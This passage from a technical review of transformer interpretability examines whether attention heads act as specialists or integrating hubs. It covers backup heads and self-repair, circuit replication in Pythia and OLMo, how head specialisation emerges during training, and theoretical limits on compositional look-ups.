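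Wang and colleagues suggest that this robustness comes from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. They did not test this explanation. Later researchers call the general phenomenon the Hydra effect or self-repair. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the compensation to backup heads, whereas Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, attributes it to later feed-forward parts.

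An experimenter who removed the name movers and looked only at the answer would have wrongly concluded that they hardly mattered.

Redundancy also makes it hard to know whether a circuit is complete. When everything outside the 26 heads was frozen at average values, the logit difference was within 13% of the full model's. But if a circuit is complete, removing some of its heads should have the same effect on the circuit as on the full model. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal had different effects, and found a gap between the circuit's and the model's logit differences as large as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

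A large effect doesn't prove that a head is a hub either. The head might supply just one essential downstream component or write a constant that the whole model depends on, or its layer might be unusually sensitive. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) removed five selected heads from OLMo 1B, and accuracy on sequences such as days and months fell by 81 percentage points. But removing random heads from the same early layers also lowered accuracy by 57.5 points on average.

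### The indirect-object task in newer models

The original circuit, path patching and the discovery of the backups all date from 2022, when GPT-2 small was already three years old. Xu tested whether similar heads do the same job in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, selecting heads by where they attend. For example, heads that attend from the end of the sentence mainly to the repeated name are candidates for S-inhibition.

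The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing the top five heads of each type. For comparison, it also gives the mean and standard deviation for ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Model | Name-mover pattern | Random heads | S-inhibition pattern | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | +7 | +2.7 ± 4.0 | −33 | −4.4 ± 7.3 |
| OLMo 1B | −17 | −9.6 ± 8.8 | −32 | −6.6 ± 9.3 |
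| OLMoE | −18 | −0.5 ± 5.1 | +1 | −10.6 ± 13.5 |

No single type of head is essential in all three models. In Pythia, removing the previous-token heads lowered accuracy by 82 points, far more than removing any other type.

The choice of random sets affected the conclusions. Xu's first random set for S-inhibition in OLMo improved accuracy, so the selected heads looked infinitely more damaging. With ten random sets, they were 4.8 times as damaging as the average set. Ratios can mislead even with ten sets. The name-mover result in OLMoE is 34 times its random average, and the S-inhibition result in Pythia is 7.4 times its own, but the Pythia result is more standard deviations from the average (3.9, compared with 3.4).

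Results from Pythia also show that removing groups of heads together can reveal effects that removing them separately does not. Removing the name-mover group slightly improved accuracy, and removing the S-inhibition group lowered it by 33 points. Removing both lowered it by 53 points and left the model slightly favouring the wrong name. When only one group was removed, the other had evidently made up for part of the loss.

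The choice of measurement also matters in OLMoE. Removing the S-inhibition group left accuracy almost unchanged but reduced the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, so the right name still usually had the higher logit, but by a much smaller margin.

Xu selected these heads by their attention patterns and did not test the paths between them. The results show that such heads can matter in newer models, but they don't establish that the heads receive and combine specialists' outputs, as the S-inhibition heads do in GPT-2. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) warns that heads with readable attention patterns are often dispensable and that some important heads are hard to interpret.

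Xu also says that GPT-2 small cannot do this task, reporting that it is 13% accurate and prefers the right name in only 57% of cases. This conflicts with the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues report and the 79.7% accuracy in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). Xu's results are the outliers and don't give a good reason to doubt the original circuit.

Specialist heads are clearer in models with a narrower purpose. In a Sudoku model, *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) identifies heads that rule out digits already present in particular rows, columns or boxes. Freezing one such head, L4H6, at its average output raised the scores of digits it should have ruled out in the middle three columns by 1.43, whereas the scores fell by 0.17 in a control comparison. This is evidence that the head has a narrow job, but it does not show which later heads combine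 the results.

### Do the same heads recur across tasks?

A head that integrates signals for one type of sentence would be more like a general hub if it also integrated signals in other tasks. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe several earlier studies that found substantial reuse of heads across tasks. In GPT-2 Medium, the circuits for indirect objects and for a task about coloured objects shared about 78% of their heads. In Llama-2 7B, heads identified from one kind of reasoning step kept more than 90% of the accuracy on other kinds.

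These findings concern whole heads, not the connections between them. A previous-token head might take part in dozens of tasks, because many calculations depend on the token before, and still be a specialist. Xu's results for OLMoE suggest something like this. Removing the previous-token heads hurt performance more than removing any other group in three of the four tasks, but it raised accuracy on indirect objects by 26 points.

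Another way to separate general heads from specialised ones is to trace their contributions over many kinds of text. Ferrando and Voita's 2024 method, Information Flow Routes, works backwards through the residual stream without paired prompts. Chen and colleagues note that its scores for input tokens cannot be negative and do not depend on which word the model is predicting. A head that contributes strongly in every domain might therefore be a general integrator, or it might resemble the first-layer heads in GPT-2, which contribute much the same thing whatever the task.

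Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, searched Gemma-9B for small sets of heads that are sufficient for grammar, for arithmetic and for arithmetic word problems. Grammar and arithmetic shared many weakly important heads, while arithmetic and word problems shared more of the consistently important ones. The most important heads for each task, which they call super-heads, hardly overlapped, and this is evidence against a single set of powerful heads serving all three tasks.

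However, their definition favours interchangeable heads, which makes a unique hub hard to find. A set counts as sufficient only if every group of $K$ heads in it can restore enough performance when the rest are off. They used $K = 10$. If one head were irreplaceable, any set of more than ten heads that included it would fail, because some groups of ten would leave it out.

The standard for "enough" was also low. With $S$ for the score, the threshold was

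$$S_{\text{without candidates}} + 0.25\,\bigl(S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{without candidates}}\bigr)$$

so ten heads needed to recover only a quarter of what the model had lost. The score itself came from a separate classifier that read the model's final layer. It measures whether the information is present, not whether the model would use it to answer correctly.

### Different circuits for the same computation

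Two circuits may do the same thing even when they look different. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task in five Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. They used rare words in some versions of the task and common words in others, and extracted 75 circuits.

The ACDC algorithm tests the connections between components one at a time and deletes any whose removal changes the predictions by less than a set amount. If two connections carry the same signal, it can delete the first one it tests and must then keep the other. Small differences in the data can therefore change which one it keeps.

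The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but repeated extractions with words of similar frequency also produced different circuits. Connections found with one group of words usually worked for the others. In the four larger models, a core shared by most of the groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, the researchers trained small models to use two different rules, and their procedure detected those differences.

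So the number of connections a head has in one extracted circuit, and therefore whether it looks like a hub, depends partly on chance. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the extraction and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

Researchers have found that testing whole components can hide errors. If a test keeps all of a component's outgoing connections when the algorithm selected only one, the circuit can appear up to 85 percentage points more accurate than it is. Similarly, keeping or removing a whole suspected hub doesn't reveal which of its connections matter.

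### Training a model with less redundancy

Kerce tried to reduce redundancy by changing the training objective. The experiment compared two six-layer models with frozen token streams, similar to those in the Dual-Stream work. One learned only from the error in its final prediction. The other also had to predict the next token after every earlier layer, with the training loss

$$L = L_5 + 0.1 \sum_{\ell=0}^{4} \frac{\ell+1}{6}\, L_\ell$$

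where $L_\ell$ is the error after layer $\ell$, counting from zero. Kerce expected this to discourage layers from duplicating one another's work, so that removing a head would have a clearer effect.

According to the paper, removing selected pairs of heads had effects 5 to 23 times larger in the model with extra supervision than in the control model. The largest ratio comes from 50 pronoun problems that require general knowledge. The average change on these was 1.15 percentage points with extra supervision and 0.05 in the control model, but both 95% intervals include zero. The difference in spread is more convincing, since the standard deviation of individual results was 6.32 points with extra supervision and 0.63 without it.

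The result for capitalisation is based on only eight test cases, and the paper gives two different values for it. Removing the heads lowered the probability of the correct answer by 11.4 points according to the table, but by 2.7 according to the heatmap. In the same heatmap, one pair of heads in the control model changed the result on gendered pronouns by 3.3 points, more than either pair did in the other model, so some effects do show up in the control model.

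All of these heads were in the last layer, so no later head could have taken over. If the control model compensated for their removal, it must have done so through heads already working in parallel or through the last feed-forward layer. So the experiment doesn't test the kind of backup that Wang and colleagues found, in which later heads change their behaviour.

### A router shared by the heads in a layer

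Taylor (2026), in *Directional Routing in Transformers*, reports a case in which a shared component seems to matter far more than individual heads. The model has 433 million parameters and twelve layers of twelve heads. Each layer also has a router, a small network that reads the residual stream averaged over the whole text. It decides how much to remove from each head's output along four learned directions:

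$$o_h' = o_h - \sum_{k=1}^{4} r_{hk}\,(o_h^\top d_{hk})\, d_{hk}$$

Here $o_h$ is the head's output, $d_{hk}$ is one of its directions, and the router sets $r_{hk}$ between 0 (remove nothing) and 1 (completely remove the part along $d_{hk}$).

| Condition | Accuracy on the induction task |
|---|---|
| Normal | 93.4% |
| All routers off | 0.0% |
| Three induction heads removed | 92.5% |
| Control heads removed | 86.6% |

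The same contrast appeared in factual recall. After "The capital of France is", turning off the routers lowered the raw score for "Paris" from 4.73 to −6.21. Removing the head that seemed most responsible for the answer slightly increased the probability of "Paris". But that probability started at only about 0.1%, so this was a weak example of recall.

Turning off all the routers changes all 144 heads at once, whereas removing a head changes only one. With the routers off, the later layers receive material that the model had learned to remove, so some of the damage may be of the kind that zero ablation causes. When Taylor fixed every router weight at 0.5, the score for "Paris" was 4.10, close to normal. For this prompt, the model apparently needed some suppression but not much input-specific control. A single fixed setting made predictions on general text much worse, however, so adjusting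 the weights to the input matters elsewhere.

A fairer comparison would freeze each router weight at its own average, first for one head and then for several. Training the model more than once would also help, since Taylor reports a single run. Even a strong result would concern a router rather than an attention head, but it would show that a model can depend heavily on shared control while its individual heads remain replaceable.

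### A fair test of a hub

Nobody has yet tested a suspected hub such as L4H7 in a way that covers all these problems. The necessary methods exist, and an experiment could combine them as follows.

Researchers should choose the hub score and select the candidate head before looking at any task results. They should also check that the head still ranks highly on different text or, for weight-based scores, in another training run.

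Tests should compare a candidate head with other heads from the same layer whose outputs have similar size and variability. The community test in GPT-2 small matched layers, but the tests of the synergistic core did not. Each layer of GPT-2 small has only twelve heads, so a candidate would rank first by chance one time in twelve. Convincing evidence would have to combine results from several candidates or models.

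**Cut the two sides separately.** To test the incoming side, an experimenter would replace what earlier heads contribute to the candidate's input, but leave their contributions in the residual stream for everything else. To test the outgoing side, they would let the candidate work normally but hide its output from later heads. The results would then distinguish several possibilities:

| Damage from cutting incoming paths | Damage from cutting outgoing paths | Likely role |
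|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | Possible hub |
| Small | Large | Broadcasting head |
| Large | Small | Receiving head |
| Small | Small | Unimportant in these tasks, or backed up |

Damage counts as "large" here if it clearly exceeds what the same cut causes in the matched controls. The experimenter would then need to patch senders and readers individually, because one strong connection could account for all of the damage on either side.

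**Test for combination.** Suppose two specialists, A and B, feed the candidate. Let $F$ be the logit difference, with subscripts for the signals that reach the candidate:

$$I = F_{AB} - F_A - F_B + F_0$$

If the task needs both signals, with a logit difference of 3 when both arrive and 0 otherwise, $I$ is 3. If either signal alone gives the full 3, $I$ is −3, which indicates redundancy. A value near 0 means the effects add up. The duplicate-token and induction heads might well give a negative value, since they send similar information.

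To measure the backups, the experimenter should remove the candidate head twice, once with all later heads held at their original outputs and once with those heads free to respond. If the damage is smaller when they can respond, the difference is an estimate of self-repair. Repeating path patching after the removal would show which heads took over, and the next step would be to remove those as well.

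Researchers should test interventions on several tasks. Copying, indirect objects, number comparisons and factual recall would be a reasonable start, along with ordinary text to detect general damage. They should report the margin between answers as well as accuracy, because OLMoE's S-inhibition heads affected only the margin. To choose further tasks, they could use the method from *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025), which was applied to Llama 3 models. It learns a gate for each head and sorts heads into those that help, interfere or make no difference. It works on any dataset and doesn't need specially paired prompts.

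## How the division of labour forms during training

The heads in a layer all have the same structure, so the design doesn't determine which one will attend to the previous token and which will detect repeated names. These differences have to develop during training.

### Why identical heads become different

If two heads in a layer start with the same weights, each has the same effect on the model's error, so gradient descent gives both the same update at every step. They stay identical throughout training unless something such as dropout treats them differently. Random starting weights avoid this by making the heads slightly different. If the model predicts better when the heads differ, gradient descent then enlarges the difference.

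The growth is roughly exponential at first. If $\delta$ is the difference between two heads along some useful direction, then

$$\frac{d\delta}{d\tau} = C\,\delta, \qquad \delta(\tau) = \delta(0)\,e^{C\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is training time (the number of steps times the learning rate) and $C$ is larger the more the model gains from separating the heads. With $C = 1$, a difference of 0.01 takes 4.6 units of time to reach 1. Halfway through, it is still only 0.1. Specialisation can therefore look sudden even though the growth rate has been constant.

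### A model with one relevant token

Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, analysed this process in a model simple enough to solve. Each input has $L$ tokens, and each token is a vector of $D$ numbers. One token, at a random position, is relevant, and the model has to output that token's vector. The other tokens are pure noise. The relevant token is noise plus a signal

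$$\hat{k} = \sum_f \theta_f\, k^*_f$$

The directions $k^*_f$, or features, are the same in every input, while their weights $\theta_f$ vary.

Each of the $H$ heads has a single learned vector $k_h$, which does the work of the query and key matrices. The model averages the heads' outputs:

$$A_{h\ell} = \frac{e^{k_h \cdot X_\ell}}{\sum_{\ell'} e^{k_h \cdot X_{\ell'}}}, \qquad \hat{y} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \sum_\ell A_{h\ell}\, X_\ell$$

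The quantity to follow is the alignment $m_{hf} = k_h \cdot k^*_f$ between each head and each feature. When $D$ is very large, the average error $\mathcal{E}$ depends only on these alignments and on a small matrix $r$, which describes the parts of the heads' vectors that lie outside the features. Training then follows

$$\frac{dm}{d\tau} = -\nabla_m \mathcal{E}(m, r), \qquad \frac{dr}{d\tau} = -\nabla_r \mathcal{E}(m, r)$$

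so a handful of numbers replaces the $H \times D$ weights.

In an example with two features, the first always has the same sign, while the second is positive in half of the inputs and negative in the rest. A head aligned with the first feature is useful on every input, but one aligned with the second would attend to the relevant token when the feature is positive and away from it when the feature is negative. The model therefore needs two heads, aligned in opposite directions, to use the second feature.

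The heads first learn the constant feature together, in an unspecialised phase. In a simulation with two heads and 10,000 dimensions, both had started to align with this feature by about $\tau = 1$. Their alignment with the changing feature stayed near zero until about $\tau = 10$, when the heads specialised.

The delay comes from the random start. A head's initial alignment with any one feature is about $\eta/\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the number of dimensions and $\eta$ sets the size of the starting weights. Exponential growth from there takes time proportional to $\log(\sqrt{D}/\eta)$. With $\eta = 1$, increasing $D$ from 10,000 to a million makes the delay only 1.5 times as long.

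### One feature after another

When there are several changing features, the heads learn them in order of strength, starting with the one whose weight varies most. Sagitova and colleagues derived the start of this sequence mathematically but relied on heuristic arguments and numerical solutions for the later stages.

During training, heads can specialise in combinations of features rather than single features. When four heads with ordinary softmax attention learn two features, they settle on the four combinations $k^*_1 + k^*_2$, $k^*_1 - k^*_2$, $-k^*_1 + k^*_2$ and $-k^*_1 - k^*_2$. Each head has a distinct role, but a researcher looking for a head dedicated to feature 1 wouldn't find one.

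The result changes if the heads share one normalisation, so that the weight on token $\ell$ becomes

$$\frac{\sum_h e^{k_h \cdot X_\ell + b_h}}{\sum_{\ell'} \sum_{h'} e^{k_{h'} \cdot X_{\ell'} + b_{h'}}}$$

where $b_h$ is a learned constant for each head. Heads now tend to align with single features. The same contrast appeared in a test with images of handwritten digits, where ordinary softmax mixed several digits in every head and the shared version gave the heads distinct digits. Whether a head has one readable job may therefore depend on the attention formula as well as the task.

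Some heads also remain redundant. With ordinary softmax, a head's attention weights sum to one, so a head that doesn't match the current signal still outputs something and adds noise to the average. If the signal can point in opposite directions, this noise keeps the error above zero no matter how well the heads are trained. Adding a constant to the softmax denominator lets a head output almost nothing, and the error can then approach zero as the signal gets stronger.

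Attention sinks may give real models a similar way to switch heads off. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) classifies 54% of the heads in the final Pythia 1B checkpoint and 78% of those in OLMo 1B as attending mainly to the first token. Sagitova and colleagues note, however, that redundant heads do practically no harm in comparable theories of in-context linear regression.

### What changes when heads depend on one another

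The single-location model has only one attention layer, with no residual stream or output projections, and none of its heads can take another's output as input. It can explain why the heads in a layer come to differ, but it cannot contain a hub.

Some heads depend on heads in earlier layers and are useful only once those exist. The usual kind of induction head, for example, needs a previous-token head to supply its keys. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) trained a two-layer model with nine heads per layer on a synthetic copying task. Around step 200, the error dropped, the first-layer heads became previous-token heads, and the second-layer heads became induction heads. At the resolution of the published curves, the two types of head appeared at the same time. Both attention patterns were clear even when averaged over all nine heads in a layer, so several heads in each layer probably did the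 same job.

### How much data specialists need

Longer training usually also means more data, so checkpoints alone cannot show whether a specialist head needs more training or more data. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, separated the two by training a small BERT model (four layers of eight heads) on fixed datasets of different sizes. BERT models predict hidden words from the text on both sides.

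The datasets ranged from 1,000 to 60,000 sequences of 128 tokens, or about 128,000 to 7.7 million tokens in total. Every run lasted 10,000 training steps, so the model went through the smallest dataset 2,560 times and the largest about 43 times. The researchers repeated each run with five random seeds and kept the checkpoint with the lowest error on unseen text.

They then tested whether any head linked words by grammar. For each word in 1,000 newspaper sentences, they found the other word that a head linked to it most strongly and checked whether this was the word's grammatical parent (for a subject, usually the verb). The score is the share of words for which the best head picked the correct parent.

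The score rose sharply over a particular range of dataset sizes, and the error on unseen text changed abruptly over the same range. In separate runs with 5,000, 20,000 and 60,000 sequences, models improved suddenly during training only when the dataset was large enough. Models trained on small datasets overfitted early. The number of sequences needed also depended on the learning rate, so the threshold is not a fixed property of BERT.

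A high score shows that at least one head matches grammatical structure, but it doesn't show that different heads handle different relations. Catteau and colleagues also scored the four most common relations separately, allowing a different best head for each. All four scores improved at about the same dataset size.

### Thresholds in theory

Catteau and colleagues also worked out data thresholds for the single-location model. They trained it on $N$ examples with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights, and measured the amount of data by $\alpha = N/D$. The data push the heads towards a feature with strength $\alpha C$, and the penalty pulls them back with strength $\lambda$. Heads start to specialise once the push is stronger. For a strong penalty and features that average to zero, the threshold and the time needed when every step brings new data are

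$$\alpha_c \approx \frac{\lambda}{C}, \qquad \tau_{\text{spec}} \approx \frac{1}{C}\log\frac{\sqrt{D}}{\eta}$$

Doubling $C$ halves both. In this limit, a stage reflects how much data the feature requires as well as how long training has run. The formulas cover only the first specialisation. The wider theory of thresholds uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics. This method has not been proved valid for this model, but simulations agreed with it in the cases tested.

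With a strong enough penalty, additional features have higher thresholds, so weaker ones need more data. In a synthetic prediction task where the next token depended on three groups of earlier positions, models trained on larger datasets used progressively more of the groups. The BERT result doesn't show this sequence, since all four relations appeared together.

When the penalty is weak, the theory also predicts a range of dataset sizes in which heads differ only because they fit different noise in the training sample. These differences don't help on new data. This is a problem for any measure that treats dissimilar attention patterns as evidence of specialists, including the dissimilarity score that Kerce and Fox used.

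### What Pythia's checkpoints show

Several studies have measured head networks using the Pythia models' public checkpoints, which span training. Wang calculated composition scores for every pair of heads in two of the models. The table gives the percentage of pairs that scored clearly above the level expected from random orientation, then the percentage that scored clearly below it. The low-scoring pairs are called "avoidant", meaning that the later head reads from directions the earlier head writes little to.

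| Model | Training step | K-composition | Q-composition | V-composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 |
| Pythia-160m | 1,000 | 61 / 0 | 73 / 0 | 15 / 7 |
| Pythia-160m | 4,000 | 48 / 17 | 66 / 8 | 22 / 45 |
| Pythia-160m | 143,000 | 50 / 27 | 65 / 16 | 21 / 63 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,000 | 79 / 0 | 84 / 0 | 56 / 0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 4,000 | 80 / 2 | 85 / 1 | 46 / 9 |
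| Pythia-2.8B | 143,000 | 55 / 14 | 52 / 12 | 27 / 50 |

Strong matches appear within the first thousand steps, and most avoidance develops later. Wang puts the start of avoidance between steps 1,000 and 4,000. This fits every column except V-composition in the smaller model, where 7% of pairs were already avoidant at step 1,000. In the larger model, most avoidance developed after step 4,000.

At step 1,000, most pairs match in their queries and keys. This may be because the heads first adopt a few strong shared directions, as they do in the unspecialised phase of the single-location model. The composition score is especially sensitive to such directions. Nobody has tested whether this happens in Pythia.

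The synergistic core in the middle layers develops more gradually. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found no such pattern at the earliest training steps of Pythia-1B, but it emerged and stabilised as training continued. They report an average for each layer, so we can't tell whether the same heads ranked highest throughout.

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) also points to the middle layers. It compared the heads' weights in Pythia-1.4B with a pattern predicted from the first stages of gradient descent. Heads in layer 13 diverged from one another faster than those in layers 2 and 24. But the paper examined only these three layers head by head, and heads can diverge on this measure without having identifiable jobs.

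*Looking Inside LLMs* reports the small-world index for seven checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. On the harder of the two sets of questions, the index rose from 0.46 at step 4,000 to 1.19 at step 143,000, while the error fell from 0.83 to 0.37. But the largest changes happened at different times. Between steps 30,000 and 65,000, the index rose by 0.25 while the error fell by only 0.06. Over the next 6,000 steps, the error fell by 0.24 while the index rose by only 0.04. The index also varies greatly across seeds, with a published spread of 0.80 for an index of 0.56 at step 11,000. The data support the conclusion that organisation and performance both increased during training, but not that they are closely linked.

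### Do specialists appear before hubs?

None of the studies cited here has followed hub heads through training. Wang tracked shares of pairs, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tracked layer averages, and *Looking Inside LLMs* tracked one number for the whole network. We therefore don't know the order in which specialists and hubs appear.

The closest evidence concerns individual types of heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) tracked the twelve strongest final induction heads in each of several 3-billion-parameter models, some of which gained depth during training by copying existing layers. Most of the strongest induction heads came from copies of early induction heads, though two started with low scores and developed the behaviour later. Function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task demonstrated in a prompt, emerged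 after induction heads. This order suggests that broader roles may develop later, but the study did not test whether function-vector heads are hubs.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) applies the same induction test to 30 checkpoints from Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. At each checkpoint, it counts the heads that attend selectively in the way induction requires and those that attend mainly to the first token. These counts can be used to compare when the two kinds of head appear across architectures and training texts. The same design could extend to hubs.

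At each checkpoint, a study of hubs could measure how strongly each head matches earlier writers and later readers compared with the other heads in its layer, how well it performs known specialist jobs, and how much damage removing it causes. It would also need checkpoints from before step 1,000, when the first strong matches form.

Researchers should trace the final hubs back through training and also identify the leading heads anew at each checkpoint, because tracing only the final hubs would miss any head that was a hub only temporarily. Part of this would need little storage with Kerce and Fox's architecture, since its routing tables are small enough to save at every step.

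If specialist scores rose before hub scores in most training runs, this would fit the idea that hubs form to use existing signals. If hub scores rose first, specialists might develop around a shared channel. The two scores could also rise together, as those of the previous-token and induction heads did in the copying task. Timing alone would not show that one type of head depends on the other. To test whether hubs depend on specialists, researchers could restart training from a checkpoint where the specialists exist but the hub does not, keep the specialists switched off, and see whether a hub still forms. As a control, they could switch off the same number of other heads instead.

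## How a hub could support compositional computation

Compositional computation means feeding the result of one operation into another. To complete "The capital of the country where Pelé was born is", a model can find Pelé's country of birth, Brazil, and then use Brazil to find the capital, Brasília. A model could also have memorised the answer, so a correct completion doesn't prove it took both steps.

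This differs from composition of heads, in which a later head uses an earlier head's output. Heads that compose can carry out a chain of operations, but feed-forward layers can also do some of the steps. Chaining, where one result is used to find the next, also differs from merging two signals. Kerce and Fox suggested that head 0 might enable compositional computation, but they described syntactic and semantic features combining in one place, which is closer to merging. A hub might help with either, but the relevant theorems are about chains.

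### Why one layer is not enough

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved a limit on chains of two look-ups. Suppose a prompt lists the mother of each of $n$ people and the profession of each of $n$ mothers, then asks for the profession of John's mother. A single layer has $H$ heads, each of which outputs $d$ numbers with $p$ bits of precision. The layer cannot answer all such questions correctly if

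$$H(d+1)\,p < n \log_2 n$$

For randomly chosen lists and questions, its error rate is then at least

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(1 - \frac{H(d+1)\,p}{n\log_2 n}\right)$$

If $n \log_2 n$ is twice the layer's capacity, for example, at least one answer in six will be wrong.

The proof treats the layer as messages between three people. Grace has the list of mothers, Faye has the list of professions, and Xavier has to answer. All three know the question. Each head's output is a weighted average over tokens, so for each head Faye can add up the part that comes from her tokens and send Xavier $d$ numbers, plus one for the tokens' total weight. With $H$ heads and $p$ bits per number, her message is $H(d+1)p$ bits long. But Faye doesn't know who John's mother is, so her message must work for every mother on her list. Distinguishing all $n^n$ possible lists of professions takes $n \log_2 n$ bits. With fewer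 bits, at least two lists produce the same message, and Xavier can't tell which one Faye has.

Composition is difficult because each head's query is computed before the information it needs has arrived. Peng and colleagues point out that this problem also arises in a single look-up such as "Where was Einstein born?" if the answer has to appear at the last token. In a one-layer model, the query at the question mark can't depend on the name "Einstein", because no head has moved that information there yet.

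The theorem doesn't restrict GPT-2 small much in practice. With 12 heads, 64 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, one layer's capacity is $12 \times 65 \times 16 = 12{,}480$ bits. The limit takes effect only from $n = 1{,}218$, which would require over 2,400 facts in a prompt, and GPT-2's context holds just 1,024 tokens. The proof allows any calculation on the heads' outputs, so a real layer may fail on much shorter lists. The theorem also applies only to facts in the prompt, whereas a model may have stored Pelé's birthplace in its weights.

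A second layer removes this obstacle. If each fact fits in one token, a first-layer head can copy the name of John's mother to the question, and a second-layer head can use that name in its query to find her profession. This is Q-composition between two heads, and it doesn't require a hub.

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the communication argument to deeper models by treating each of $L$ attention layers as one round of messages. It shows that a longer chain, called $L$-sequential function composition, is hard for such a system. Peng and colleagues also show that, if a widely accepted but unproven conjecture about computer memory holds, a model with a fixed number of layers cannot solve some chained problems once the prompt is long enough.

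### Long chains need depth

A chain of $k$ look-ups doesn't need $k$ layers. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) studied a task that repeats the induction step. In the sequence "b a e b c a b e b d e a", the last token is "a", and "b" followed the previous "a", so the one-hop answer is "b". The token after the "b" before that one is "c", so the two-hop answer is "c".

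Sanford and colleagues proved that a transformer can solve the $k$-hop task with

$$L = \lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

layers and one head per layer, where the brackets mean rounding down. The number of layers grows so slowly because the model can double the length of its jumps. Take eight hops. After two layers, every position holds a pointer to the place one hop back. In the third layer, each position attends to where its pointer leads and copies the pointer stored there, which gives it a pointer two hops back. The fourth layer extends this to four hops and the fifth to eight.

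They also argued that substantially shallower models would fail. Many communicating machines can simulate a transformer layer in a few rounds of computation. If a very shallow transformer could solve the $k$-hop task, these machines could therefore quickly distinguish one large cycle in a graph from two cycles half as long. This would contradict the conjecture that they need a logarithmic number of rounds to do so. The lower bound depends on this unproven conjecture. It also applies only when both $k$ grows with the length of the text and the model's width times its number of heads per layer grows more slowly than $k$.

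Sanford and colleagues found a similar pattern in models with two to six layers trained on sequences of 100 tokens. A four-layer model did well up to 4 hops, a five-layer model up to 8 and a six-layer model up to 16. The attention patterns also resembled the intermediate pointers in the proof.

Neither theorem requires a hub. The $k$-hop construction has one head per layer, so it has no parallel specialists for a hub to combine. It needs enough layers in sequence. However, the construction can use any function to compute the queries, keys and values at each position, while a real head can only apply a matrix. A theorem about what a transformer can represent also doesn't show which solution training will find, so hubs might still make composition easier to learn.

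### The case for a hub

Suppose one specialist finds people's birthplaces, another finds the countries where rivers reach the sea, and a third finds where dances originated. Each might write "Brazil" into the residual stream in a different direction. Later heads that find capitals, languages and currencies would each have to learn to read all three versions. A hub could translate each specialist's output once into a common format, so the later heads would need to learn only that format.

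The saving grows with the number of heads. Linking twelve specialists directly to twenty later heads takes 240 connections, but linking them all through a hub takes only 32. Generalisation may be the more important benefit. A later head that can find a country's capital from a birthplace could also find it from a river or a dance the first time that combination came up, because the country would arrive in the same format.

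A single head could do this translation under favourable conditions. Suppose specialist $s$ writes $U_s a_s$, where $a_s$ is a list of 64 numbers and the columns of $U_s$ are its 64 writing directions, all perpendicular and of length one. If the specialists' subspaces are also perpendicular to one another, the hub can use the value matrix

$$W_V = \sum_s T_s U_s^\top, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad v = \sum_s T_s a_s$$

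where $T_s$ translates that specialist's code into the common one. The hub's output matrix then writes $v$ in the 64 directions that later heads read.

This works cleanly if only one specialist is active at a position. If several are active, the hub adds their translated outputs together, and a later head may be unable to separate their contributions. The specialists could avoid this by using different parts of the 64 dimensions, but each would then have fewer dimensions to use.

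Under this scheme, the Projection Kernel score, which drew attention to L4H7, would miss a perfectly balanced hub. Twelve non-overlapping subspaces would fill GPT-2 small's residual stream, and their scores with any one reader would add up to exactly 64. A hub that read all twelve equally would therefore score $64/12 \approx 5.33$ with each, the same as the average for random subspaces.

### The case against needing one

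The favourable conditions are unlikely to hold across a whole model. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, which is only enough for 12 subspaces of 64 dimensions without overlap, and the first layer's heads could fill them all. The model's 144 heads together write to $144 \times 64 = 9{,}216$ dimensions, twelve times the number available, so they have to share directions. The embeddings and feed-forward layers also write to the stream. Specialists can still keep their signals apart if each uses only a few directions at a time, or if they are rarely active together.

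A hub can also read only a limited number of dimensions. L4H7 can read 64, and there are 48 heads in the layers before it. If it had to keep all 48 outputs separate and divide the dimensions equally, each output would get about 1.3. That might be enough for a yes-or-no signal, such as whether a name has already appeared, but probably not for the identity of a country. If only four specialists mattered at a given position, each could have 16 dimensions.

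The objection to L4H7 as a relay also applies to a translating hub, since later heads can already read the specialists' output from the residual stream. A hub could do more by moving information to a position that lacks it, though many ordinary heads do that too.

Routing signals through a hub uses extra layers. A specialist and a head that reads its output directly need only two layers, but a hub between them adds a third. The doubling construction could follow 1,024 hops in GPT-2 small's twelve layers. If each doubling needed an extra layer for a hub, the model would have room for only five doublings, or 32 hops. This drawback would be smaller if only some steps used the hub, or if other useful work took place in the same layers.

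Attention heads are also limited in how they can combine signals. Once its attention weights are set, a head's output is a linear function of its values. If signals A and B arrive through the values at the same position, the hub can add them but cannot compute "A and B" or "A but not B". It can respond to such combinations through its attention pattern, which comes from multiplying queries and keys and applying a softmax. Otherwise, a feed-forward layer has to compute them. Feed-forward layers are nonlinear and read the whole residual stream rather than 64 dimensions, so they may be better suited to integrating signals at a single position.

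The main alternative to a hub is to have more integrating heads, each serving one task or a few related tasks, as the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small do. These heads only need to read from the few specialists relevant to their task, and different tasks can use different layers. But the model may have to learn the same translation several times, and it may fail at a new combination of steps even when it can do each step in other questions.

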